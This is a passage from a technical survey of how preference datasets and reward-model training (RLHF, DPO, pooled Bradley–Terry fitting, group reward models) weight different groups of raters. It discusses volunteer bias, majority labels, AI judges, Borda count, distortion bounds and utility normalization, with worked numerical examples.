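| Community Alignment | 3,603 | One person, 249 conversations | At most 0.4% |

Volunteered ratings have no quotas or limits unless a developer adds them. If a chat product lets users rate answers, those who use it most have the most chances to rate. Among PRISM's participants in late 2023, 7% used language models every day, 21% every week and 20% every month. If each had rated one answer on every day of use, the daily users would have supplied about two thirds of the ratings. A developer could avoid this by counting each user once, as in the per-rater correction described earlier.

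Websites where visitors compare two models also rely on volunteers. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and to data from one such site, Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and several open models ranked higher. Kirk and colleagues describe the users of such sites as a narrow community that makes many coding and other practical requests. The rankings could therefore differ because of the topics as well as the people.

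### Which answers raters can choose between

A group can supply many comparisons and still have little influence if none of the answers it chooses between reflects what it wants. Zhang and colleagues studied this using two dimensions from international surveys of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

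The researchers first asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose between answers written to differ on these dimensions. Preferences varied widely within every country. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers were almost all secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

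Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from a model at random, as developers usually do. Only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. In most sets, then, a rater with traditional values could choose only among secular answers, so the choice might reflect length or tone but would reveal nothing about the rater's values.

To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o in place of human raters. In one test, GPT-4o always chose the more traditional answer. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on these choices, using ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained model gave the more traditional answer in 56% of comparisons with its untrained version. The figure was 81% when a single model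 wrote four answers at once and was told to represent diverse values. A model with 70 billion parameters gave almost the same results.

In both cases, the simulated traditional raters supplied 100% of the comparisons, but with the original answers the model barely changed. Reweighting groups would not have helped, because the answers themselves lacked the necessary information. Community Alignment therefore uses the method that produces more varied answers. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately different answers and one ordinary Llama answer.

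### Filters and majority labels

Developers also discard some judgments before training. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, and Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the rater marked the weakest available preference. Either rule shifts weight toward groups with firmer opinions. If groups A and B each make 100 comparisons, and raters mark the weakest preference in 40 of A's and 10 of B's, the second rule leaves 60 from A and 90 from B. A's share falls from 50% to 40%.

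A developer may also reject raters who often disagree with the researchers or with other raters, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of carelessness. But people also disagree because they want different things, and an agreement score doesn't distinguish between these causes. Bai and colleagues tried having workers review each other's conversations, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Filtering on those scores would have removed judgments mainly where opinions differ most. Bai and colleagues decided not to filter this way, even though their workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

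InstructGPT's screening used agreement, but there is little sign that it produced an unusually uniform pool. The contractors who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate set of raters from the same vendors who had not taken the screening test.

Majority labels have a more predictable effect. Several people judge the same pair, and the developer keeps only the answer most of them chose. Suppose two groups disagree about a pair, members of the same group all vote the same way, and the developer picks raters at random. If 10% of raters belong to the smaller group, 10% of individual judgments follow its preference. But the smaller group wins a vote among three raters only if at least two of them belong to it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

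| Labels used for training | Labels that follow a 10% group | Labels that follow a 30% group |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual judgment | 10% | 30% |
| Majority of three raters | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Majority of five raters | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Only pairs on which all three raters agree | 0.1% | 7.3% |

More raters per pair make the label a more reliable measure of the majority's view, so the minority's view disappears from the data. Combining voting with an agreement filter, as in the last row, removes nearly every trace of a 10% group on the pairs where that group differs from everyone else. Giving the group a larger weight afterward would not help, because the labels no longer record who disagreed.

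Majority labels also depend on whom the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs, so their "majority" often depends on a rule for breaking ties. The crowd and expert labels had opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule.

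Jha avoided this problem by looking at the 2,885 pairs on which the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. The two pools still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a separate label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These are probably the easier pairs, so the two pools may choose opposite winners more often across all pairs.

Yet when Jha used each pool's labels to rank the six language models in the dataset, the two rankings were identical, because most of the reversals canceled out in the averages. A reward model learns from each label separately, so the reversals could still change what it learns, but Jha did not train one to test this. A developer who compared only the rankings would miss this possible effect.

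### Labels from AI models

A developer can also have an AI model choose the better answer. These labels are cheap, so they can easily outnumber human ones. In the running example, the three groups supplied 3,600 comparisons. If the developer added 32,400 labeled by an AI model, the model would have 90% of the weight in pooled training, and group C's share would fall from 10% to 1%.

An AI judge belongs to no demographic group, but its choices can resemble one group's more than another's. Jha tested three open models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, as judges on MultiPref. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders, it agreed with the crowd majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. On pairs where the two majorities differed and the judge agreed with one of them, it agreed with the crowd 54% to 58%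 of the time. Using such a judge would therefore unintentionally give crowdworkers slightly more influence than experts on those pairs.

The lean is small compared with other sources of error. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' preference on 24% to 45% of pairs. In another test, when only the required reply format changed, a judge's verdicts matched its earlier ones 47% of the time. The influence that AI labels give each human group may therefore depend on prompt details unrelated to the groups.

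### What developers disclose

Calculating a group's comparison share requires knowing who made each comparison. PRISM and Community Alignment are among the few public datasets that include this information. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalized training, still builds on PRISM partly for this reason. Jha points out that HelpSteer2, another public dataset, contains only combined scores, with no record of individual raters.

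Anthropic surveyed its 2022 workers anonymously, which protected their privacy but, as Ganguli and colleagues note, prevented them from studying how demographics affected the red-team attacks. For the same reason, the surveys can't show what share of the comparisons came from women or older people, for example. Zhang and colleagues list 115 annotators for Anthropic's public data, but that appears to be only the number who answered the survey, since the red-team data alone came from 324 workers.

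None of these figures describes the raters behind a current commercial model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pools date from 2022, and Community Alignment, which Meta collected in 2025, is a research dataset. Jha suspected that the AI judges leaned toward the crowd's preferences because crowdworkers had supplied the preference data used to train them, but could not test this because the source of that data was unknown.

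Outsiders can still compare a finished reward model's scores with public opinion. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and converted their scores into a distribution of opinions. Ranking demographic groups by how closely a model matched their opinions gave a similar order across the models. On average, the models' distributions were closest to the opinions of people with low incomes, people with less formal education and people from the South, and furthest from those of Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal.

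A reward model's resemblance to a group does not show who the raters were. A model that gives similar scores to every option will look closest to whichever group is most divided, even if nobody from that group rated an answer. Some of the reward model's leanings may also come from the language model it was built on.

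## What pooled training averages, and how it differs from average utility

Suppose a developer avoids every distortion described so far. The raters match the target population exactly, everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, and the developer discards none. Each group's share of the comparisons then equals its share of the population. Pooled training still may not maximize the population-weighted sum of rewards, because it averages how often people choose an answer, while the weighted sum averages how much they value it.

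### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias show the difference in *The Sign Estimator* with two types of people and one pair of answers. The second answer has a utility of 0 for everyone, while the first is worth +1 to 70% of people and −3 to the other 30%. The first answer's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the second is better on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group picks the first answer σ(1) = 73.1% of the time and the smaller group picks it σ(−3) = 4.7% of the time. A representative sample therefore picks it 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 4.7% = 52.6% of the time. The reward model matches this rate by giving the first answer a reward of +0.10, so training pushes the policy toward the answer with lower average utility.

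A larger loss for the minority hardly changes the outcome. If the first answer were worth −100 to them, its average utility would fall to −29.3, but the rate at which the sample picks it would fall only to 51.2%, because the minority's rate of picking it can't go below 0%. When the majority's utility is +1 and its share is above 68.4%, the sample picks the majority's answer more than half the time, however large the minority's loss.

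*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and mildly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Pooled training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. High-income students are overrepresented in this example, but the calculation above shows that a representative sample could give the same result.

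The size of the problem depends on how consistently people choose. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4, so averaging choice probabilities is nearly the same as averaging utilities. Further from zero, the function flattens, so additional utility barely changes the probability of a choice. The table shows the same two groups with all their utilities multiplied by a constant.

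| Utility to the 70% | Utility to the 30% | Average utility | How often the sample picks the first answer | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.02 | 49.5% | −0.02 |
| 1 | −3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | +0.10 |
| 3 | −9 | −0.6 | 66.7% | +0.69 |

In the first row, people choose almost at random, and the fitted reward is very close to the average utility. In the last row, people nearly always choose what they prefer, and the result is close to a 70–30 vote. Inconsistent choices are useful here because they carry information about how strong a preference is.

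### How much a strong preference counts

A reward model scores many answers using shared features. Aouad and colleagues assume that a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, with that person's weights given by the vector β (unrelated to the β in the KL penalty). If X is the first answer's features minus the second's, the person picks the first with probability σ(Xᵀβ).

Pooled training fits a single vector β̂ to everyone. It stops where the gradient of the loss is zero:

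E[σ(Xᵀβ̂) X] = E[σ(Xᵀβ) X]

The right side averages over people as well as comparisons. If X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, a standard result called Stein's lemma says that E[σ(Xᵀb) X] equals E[σ′(Xᵀb)] · Σb for any fixed vector b. Applying it to both sides and canceling Σ gives

β̂ ∝ E[w(β) β], where w(β) = E[σ′(Xᵀβ)]

The population's average preference, E[β], weights everyone equally. Pooled training also weights each person by w(β), the average slope of the logistic function over the comparisons that person might see. The slope is 0.25 when the two options have equal utility and falls as the choice becomes more certain, so each unit of a confident person's utility counts for less.

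Aouad and colleagues then say that w(β)β tends to zero as preferences become stronger, so that pooled training ignores the people who care most, but this does not follow from their formula. The weight w(β) tends to zero only about as fast as 1/‖β‖, where ‖β‖, the length of the vector β, measures the strength of the preference. The product therefore levels off at a constant. The following values are for independent features with variance 1.

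| Strength of preference, ‖β‖ | Weight, w(β) | Influence, w(β) × ‖β‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.151 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| Very large | About 0.40/‖β‖ | 0.40 |

In pooled training, someone with a preference of strength 10 has about 1.9 times the influence of someone with a preference of strength 1, compared with 10 times in a sum of utilities. Pooled training still gives stronger preferences more influence, but it caps that influence. A group whose members feel more strongly than others therefore gets less weight per unit of utility than its share of the comparisons suggests.

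### Borda count

When there are more than two answers, a single reward function often can't reproduce the choice rate for every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a random person prefers a given answer to another. The name comes from a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals voters rank below it.

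The loss is lowest where its gradient is zero, which happens when the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals that answer's average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, so scores rank answers in the same order as their average win rates in the data. The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to appear, that there is unlimited data, and that the reward function can give each answer any score.

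In the running example, when each group supplies comparisons in proportion to its population, X beats Y 57% of the time and Z 53% of the time, for an average of 55%. Z averages 50% and Y 45%. The population-weighted sums put the options in the same order, so the Borda count doesn't change the ranking here.

Pooled training can do harm in other cases, partly because an answer's Borda count depends on which other answers it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of rater. The first type's rewards for three answers are 6, 1 and 4, and the second type's are 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward, 5, against 4.5 for the first. DPO ranks the second answer above the first if the third makes up 2% of the answers that raters see, but reverses that order if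 the third makes up 4%. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data would not help.

Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards behind responses to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each response option appears in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough to change the ranking. Survey answers are much simpler than chatbot answers, so these rates may not carry over to chatbots.

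Borda count can also favor an answer that few people like much. Suppose one third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0, and the last third value medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But medium summaries beat each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so pooled training ranks them first.

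### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

A better algorithm can't generally solve the problem with the same data. The population in the first example picks the first answer 52.6% of the time, and so does a population in which that answer is worth +0.10 to everyone. If each person makes one comparison, the two populations produce statistically identical data, but the average utility is −0.2 in the first and +0.10 in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove that without information about who made which comparison, no method can learn to rank answers by average utility for every possible population.

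*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility pooled training can lose. It assumes that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people pick answer x over y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))). The number s (β in the paper) sets how consistently people choose. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility that was possible.

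With one comparison per person, even with unlimited data, the distortion of every method is at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is 1.08 when s = 1, 2.5 when s = 5 and 5.0 when s = 10. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of head-to-head comparisons. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis.

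| Method | Distortion for large s, no limit on KL divergence | Distortion for large s, with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, at most of order s² | At least exponential in s |

If the choice of one answer in a pair also depends on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. RLHF probably does worse with a KL limit partly because the policy then depends on the sizes of the reward gaps as well as on the ranking. Nash learning keeps its guarantee however the pairs are sampled.

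These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28. Their own method lowered it to 1.08 by giving different groups different answers, which a single shared policy can't do. They also prove that tailoring answers to groups can't improve on the worst-case bound when the system's information about users is unrelated to their preferences.

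### Linking judgments by the same person

Knowing which comparisons came from the same person provides some of the missing information. Suppose each person in the two populations above judges the same pair twice, independently. In the first population, people repeat their choice 70% of the time, because most have a clear preference. In the second, where everyone is nearly indifferent, they repeat it 50% of the time.

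Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Let Δ be the difference in a person's utility between two answers, and Δ̄ its average over people. Then

E[σ(Δ)] ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) · Var(Δ)

Ordinary DPO in effect keeps only the first term on the right. The second term accounts for how much people differ. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance from pairs of comparisons by the same person, without needing to know anything else about that person. In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three types of people, the average reward was highest near the favorite answers of two types. Ordinary DPO preferred answers near the third type's favorite, and the correction moved the policy toward the answers with the highest average reward.

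The correction may not be enough when a minority is strongly opposed. Its second term is zero when two answers are tied on average, so on a single pair it can change the size of the fitted gap but can reverse its direction only if the variance is above 4. In the example with 70% at +1 and 30% at −3, the variance is 3.36, so the worse answer would still come out ahead. In a simulation by Shirali and colleagues, a stronger correction than the theory suggests worked better, and it would also lower this threshold.

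A second method needs one rater of every type to judge every pair. It trains only on the pairs where they all agree, which works because of a convenient property of the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that everyone picks the first answer, as opposed to everyone picking the second, are

Π σ(Δ_u) / σ(−Δ_u) = exp(Σ Δ_u)

The logarithm of these odds is exactly the sum of the types' utilities. The agreement filters described earlier erase a minority's influence because they choose raters at random. Here the panel includes every type, so any type can block agreement.

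Shirali and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on the preferences of three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. To build the dataset, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. Real panels would have to discard most disagreements. To weight the two types in the earlier example by population, a panel would need seven members of the larger group and three of the smaller, and all ten would agree on only about one such pair in 10,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss function of this kind that trains a policy directly and reaches the right optimum must discard all pairs with disagreement.

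They suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores instead. This uses all the data but works only if the models' scores are on comparable scales. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using how long raters take to choose to estimate average utility. It assumes that all raters have the same threshold for deciding, so a group that reads more slowly could distort the estimate.

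### The pooled model behaves like an average of individual models

The results so far concern the rewards that pooled training learns, but Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive how the resulting model behaves. For each request, the model chooses between two options, picking the first with a learned probability p. Its impact is the average, over all requests, of (p − ½) times the difference between the options' features (the first option's minus the second's). If utilities are linear in the features, the impact determines how much each person gains or loses compared with a model that chooses at random.

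Let θ_n be person n's preference vector, λ_n that person's share of the comparisons, and ψ(θ) the impact of a model with preferences θ. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that

ψ(pooled model) = Σ λ_n ψ(θ_n)

The pooled model's impact is the average of the impacts of models trained for one person each, weighted by each person's share of the comparisons. Everyone fares as well as they would if the system picked a rater at random for each request, with probabilities equal to those shares, and chose as that rater would. So the effects of pooled training on people are closer to those of groups taking turns than to those of the weighted sum.

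The result needs four assumptions:

- Utilities are linear in a fixed set of features.
- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.
- The deployed model faces the same mix of requests as in training.
- Each person has the same share of the comparisons on every request.

The last assumption is doubtful when groups ask about different topics. The model in the theorem also chooses answers with the same probabilities as raters. A policy trained to maximize the fitted reward with a weak KL penalty picks the higher-scoring answer more often than raters do, so the theorem describes it less well.

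If people always choose what they prefer and contribute equally, pooled training becomes a lottery over each person's ideal model, which can fall well short of the highest possible average welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated preferences from four datasets of human choices and calculated the percentage of that welfare the lottery would lose. The loss was 15.7% for choices about who should receive a kidney, 26.0% for Community Alignment, 31.0% for food donations, and 41.8% for Moral Machine, a large set of choices about whom a vehicle should spare in an accident. The loss was greater where people were more evenly divided. In theory, it can approach 100% when a few people care intensely and nearly everyone else leans slightly the other way.

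A developer who keeps pooled training can sometimes improve average welfare by changing the weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues study how average welfare changes when one training source, meaning one person's judgment of one comparison, gets slightly more weight. This effect equals the gap between that person's choice probability and the model's, multiplied by the importance of that comparison for welfare. At the pooled solution, the effects average to zero over the training data, but individual effects can be positive or negative. If the training weights are the best possible, every individual effect must be zero. So whenever pooled training leaves some source with a nonzero effect, moving weight toward the sources with positive effects improves welfare. This theorem still assumes linear utilities and Bradley–Terry choices, and also that the training comparisons vary along every feature.

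They also prove that the right weights can always recover the weighted average of people's preferences if the weights can vary between comparisons. In the two-type example, the target is σ(−0.2) = 45%. Giving the larger group 59% of the weight on that pair, instead of 70%, would produce it exactly. But on the milder pair, with utilities of 0.1 and −0.3, the larger group needs its full 70%, so no single set of group weights is right for both pairs. Setting each group's weight to its population share therefore only approximates the population-weighted sum, and calculating the exact weights would require knowing the utilities in advance.

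### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy that works with anonymous comparisons and changes only the loss function. Their sign estimator fits a reward function that agrees with the raters' choices in as many comparisons as possible. Unlike the logistic loss, this count of agreements ignores how far apart the two answers' scores are. Gradient-based training can't optimize a count directly, so they use a smooth approximation and make it steeper as training proceeds.

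Anonymous data can't reveal average utility in general, so the method has to assume that people's utilities are symmetric around the average, meaning that for every deviation from the average, the opposite deviation is equally common. The majority then always prefers the answer in each pair with the higher average utility, so matching the majority's choice on every pair is enough to rank all answers correctly by average utility. Normally distributed preferences, which economists often assume, meet this condition.

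Symmetry alone does not ensure that ordinary pooled training recovers the direction of the average preferences. Aouad and colleagues give an example with two features, in which half of the people have preferences (2, −1) and the other half (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so the second feature should not matter. But the first half have stronger preferences and so get a smaller weight w(β). The pooled fit therefore gives the second feature a positive coefficient and points about 13° away from the average.

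To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 people, based on each person's responses to a long survey, and state how likely each was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. Ordinary pooled training disagreed with the average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. The angle between the fitted and true preference vectors was 63° with pooled training and 41° with the sign estimator. When they increased the variance of people's preferences twelvefold, the disagreement rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorted raters into two, three or five clusters and fitted a reward model to each, even though that method used information about who made each comparison.

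The simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But the simulated people were fairly similar, since the choice probabilities of two people differed by only 10 percentage points on average, and real raters may disagree more. If two groups are different sizes and everyone within a group has the same preferences, those preferences can never be symmetric around their average on a pair of answers where the groups differ. With 70% of people at +1 and 30% at −3, most comparisons still favor the first answer, and the sign estimator picks it just as ordinary pooled training does.

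## How the scale of group reward models alters the weights

A developer who fits a separate reward model to each group can state the groups' weights openly. But each weight multiplies that group's scores, and the spread of scores differs between models. A group with widely spread scores therefore gets more influence than its stated weight suggests.

Suppose the fitted model for group g returns

r̂_g(x, y) = s_g · r_g(x, y) + c_g(x)

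where s_g is the model's reward scale and c_g(x) is an offset that is the same for every answer to a prompt. The weighted sum is then

Σ w_g r̂_g(x, y) = Σ (w_g s_g) · r_g(x, y) + Σ w_g c_g(x)

The last term is the same for all answers, so it doesn't affect the trained policy. The scale does, because it multiplies group g's weight, making the effective weight w_g s_g.

In the running example with population weights, X has a total of 0.60 and Z has 0.46. If C's scores are three times too large, Z's total rises to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.66, and Z beats X, as it would with any factor above 2.4. C's share of the effective weights rises from 10% to 25%. With β = 0.1, the trained model would give Z 63% of the time instead of 19%.

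A developer could avoid the problem by multiplying rewards instead of adding them. *Nash welfare*, the product of everyone's utilities, ranks answers the same way whatever the scale of each utility, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes. Tripling C's scores, for example, triples the product for every answer. But the ranking by product depends on the offsets, which comparisons do not determine. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum ranks answers the same way whatever offsets the fitted models have. Xiong and Singh, who study non-linear formulas, fix the offsets by convention, requiring every reward to have the same average under a chosen base policy.

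### What sets the scale

Suppose members of group g get Δu more utility from one answer than from another, and choose it with probability σ(Δu/τ_g), where a larger τ_g means less consistent choices. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their comparisons gives a reward gap of Δu/τ_g. If Δu is 1 for two groups, but τ is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, the first picks the better answer 88% of the time and the second 62%. The fitted gaps are 2 and 0.5, so the first group gets four times as much effective weight per person.

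Gölz and colleagues avoid this in their analysis by assuming that everyone is equally consistent. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a variant of the Bradley–Terry model that gives each annotator a separate consistency. That variant assumes that all annotators perceive the same underlying scores, so only noise can make some choose more reliably than others. This assumption doesn't hold for groups with different preferences, because they don't share the same scores.

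Disagreement within a group also lowers the scale of the group's reward model, because the model averages members' choices, as pooled training does. If every member has a reward gap of 4 between two answers, with 75% favoring the first and 25% the second, the average gap is 2 but the fitted gap is only 1.05.

Part of a group reward model's scale comes from how developers train it, not from the group's preferences. If a group always picks the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers' scores grows, so no finite gap fits best. Developers therefore stop training at some point or penalize large scores. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) adds a penalty of 0.025 times the sum of the squared scores for this reason. With two answers and a group that always chooses the first, that penalty gives a gap of about 2.6, while a penalty one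 tenth as large gives a gap of about 4.5.

The amount of data matters too. Consider one pair with a true gap of 1, n comparisons, and a penalty of (λ/2)d² on the fitted gap d, added to the total loss. The best fit satisfies n(σ(1) − σ(d)) = λd. With λ = 5, and choices at exactly the expected rate, the fitted gaps are:

| Comparisons | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.31 |

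A small group can therefore lose influence twice, first through a low population weight and then through a reward model whose scores have shrunk toward zero. If A and B had 1,000 comparisons on each pair and C had 10, C's stated weight of 10% would act like about 3%. But a large network trained for many passes on a few comparisons can learn to predict them all with near certainty, which inflates the scores and gives the group more than its stated weight.

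### Confident groups count for more

*The Sign Estimator* shows that pooled training discounts people who choose confidently. Adding scores fitted separately for each group removes that discount, so a group's influence grows in proportion to its confidence, with no upper limit.

In the earlier example, 70% of people had a gap of +1 and 30% had a gap of −3, and pooled training picked the first answer. Separate models recover both gaps, so their population-weighted sum favors the second. This is an improvement if the smaller group has three times as much at stake. But if its true gap is −1 and its members choose three times as consistently, the comparisons would look the same, and the separate models would again return +1 and −3. The true average would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so pooled training would have picked the right answer.

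Noise that affects everyone equally does not cause this problem. In the three-answer example, one type of rater has rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other has 3, 9 and 4. Shirali and colleagues find that doubling everyone's noise changes which of the first two answers DPO prefers, but not the ranking by average reward. If only the second type's noise doubled, however, its fitted rewards would halve to 1.5, 4.5 and 2, and the sum would favor the first answer instead of the second.

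### Comparing utility between people

Economists call this difficulty the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. A person's choices can show that a change from tea to coffee matters more to them than a change from beer to wine, but not whether it matters more to them than to someone else. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) describes a broad consensus that such comparisons need external value judgments, and proposes a common unit, such as one more unit of a good that adds the same amount to everyone's utility.

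Adding raw Bradley–Terry scores already involves a judgment of this kind. It resembles a proposal by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth to treat the smallest improvement a person can notice as equally valuable for everyone. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) defends the idea and derives it from a weak condition on social preferences. Psychologists commonly call a difference noticeable if people detect it 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% choice rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so adding raw scores amounts to counting noticeable differences.

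Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of two colleagues who both want the one reserved parking space. One uses a wheelchair and would notice a little extra distance, while the other would not, so the wheelchair user should get the space. Giving more weight to people who notice smaller differences is less convincing for chatbot answers. A copy editor may notice many more differences between two drafts than a casual reader does, without having any greater need for the better one.

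People use rating scales differently, so asking raters how strongly they feel does not put their preferences on a common scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. Response times have the same problem, so *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing them only within similar sets of judgments, such as those by one annotator.

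### Equal range

The oldest remedy sets each group's worst answer to 0 and its best to 1:

r̃_g(y) = (r_g(y) − min r_g) / (max r_g − min r_g)

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) shows that a weakened version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for combining preferences leads to exactly this rule, followed by an unweighted sum. Arrow's original conditions can't all hold together. The main change from them is that social preferences can respond to how strong individual preferences are.

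The equal-range rule assumes that going from worst to best is equally important for every group. Critics doubt this, and Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) recall an old example in *Fair Utilitarianism*. When a rich person and a poor person take small gambles over $1, the rule treats the dollar as equally important to both. They also give the usual reply, that the rule reflects a view about fairness and isn't meant to measure how much people enjoy each option.

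The result also depends on which answers define the worst and the best. Peitler and Schlag give an example with five children and two options. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the second, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options set the range, each child's preference counts as a full point, and the first option wins by 4 to 1. If the range also covers options in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy is worth only a tiny fraction of a point, and the second option wins. Peitler and Schlag give a set of axioms for each choice of range.

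A wide range also has a drawback, because a chatbot can produce almost any text. In the running example with equal weights, Z wins with 0.60 against 0.33 for X and Y. Suppose we add a fourth answer that A and B rate at 0 and that C finds insulting and rates at −5. On C's new scale, X and Y rise from 0 to 0.83 while Z stays at 1. X and Y now total 0.61 each and beat Z, although the insulting answer comes last. Adding this one answer cuts C's influence on the choice among X, Y and Z to a sixth of what it was.

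### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalizing the variance instead:

r̃_g(y) = (r_g(y) − μ_g) / SD_g

Here μ_g and SD_g are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards over a set of answers. The article is mainly about how to weigh moral theories when one is unsure which is right, but it treats weighing people's preferences as the same formal problem. Its guiding principle is "equal say", which means that parties with the same stated weight should have equal influence.

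The article treats a party's rewards for n answers as a point in n-dimensional space. A party that is indifferent between all answers has no say, so distance from the nearest indifferent point can measure how much say a party has. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, so equal say means equal variance. Other definitions of distance lead to other rules, including equal range. A second argument supports equal variance more directly. If equal say means that a tiny increase in any party's weight brings that party the same expected gain, measured in the normalized units, only equal variance achieves this.

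Equal range and equal variance differ most when the groups' rewards are distributed differently. Suppose one group gives 50 of 100 answers a reward of 0 and the other 50 a reward of 1, while a second group gives one answer 0, one answer 1, and the other 98 a reward of 0.5. Both groups' rewards have a range of 1, so equal range leaves them unchanged, and the first group dominates nearly every choice between two random answers. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.07, so equal variance multiplies the second group's rewards by about seven relative to the first's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the equal-range result absurd. In their example, someone with only 1% confidence in an absolute ban on lying could not lie to a murderer to save her family, because under the ban every lie would count as the worst possible outcome.

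Scaling every group's rewards to equal variance exaggerates the preferences of a group that hardly cares about any of the answers. Rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 become identical to rewards of 0, 5 and 10. The scaling also restores the influence of a small group whose scores a penalty has shrunk, but if those scores are mostly estimation error, it enlarges the error too.

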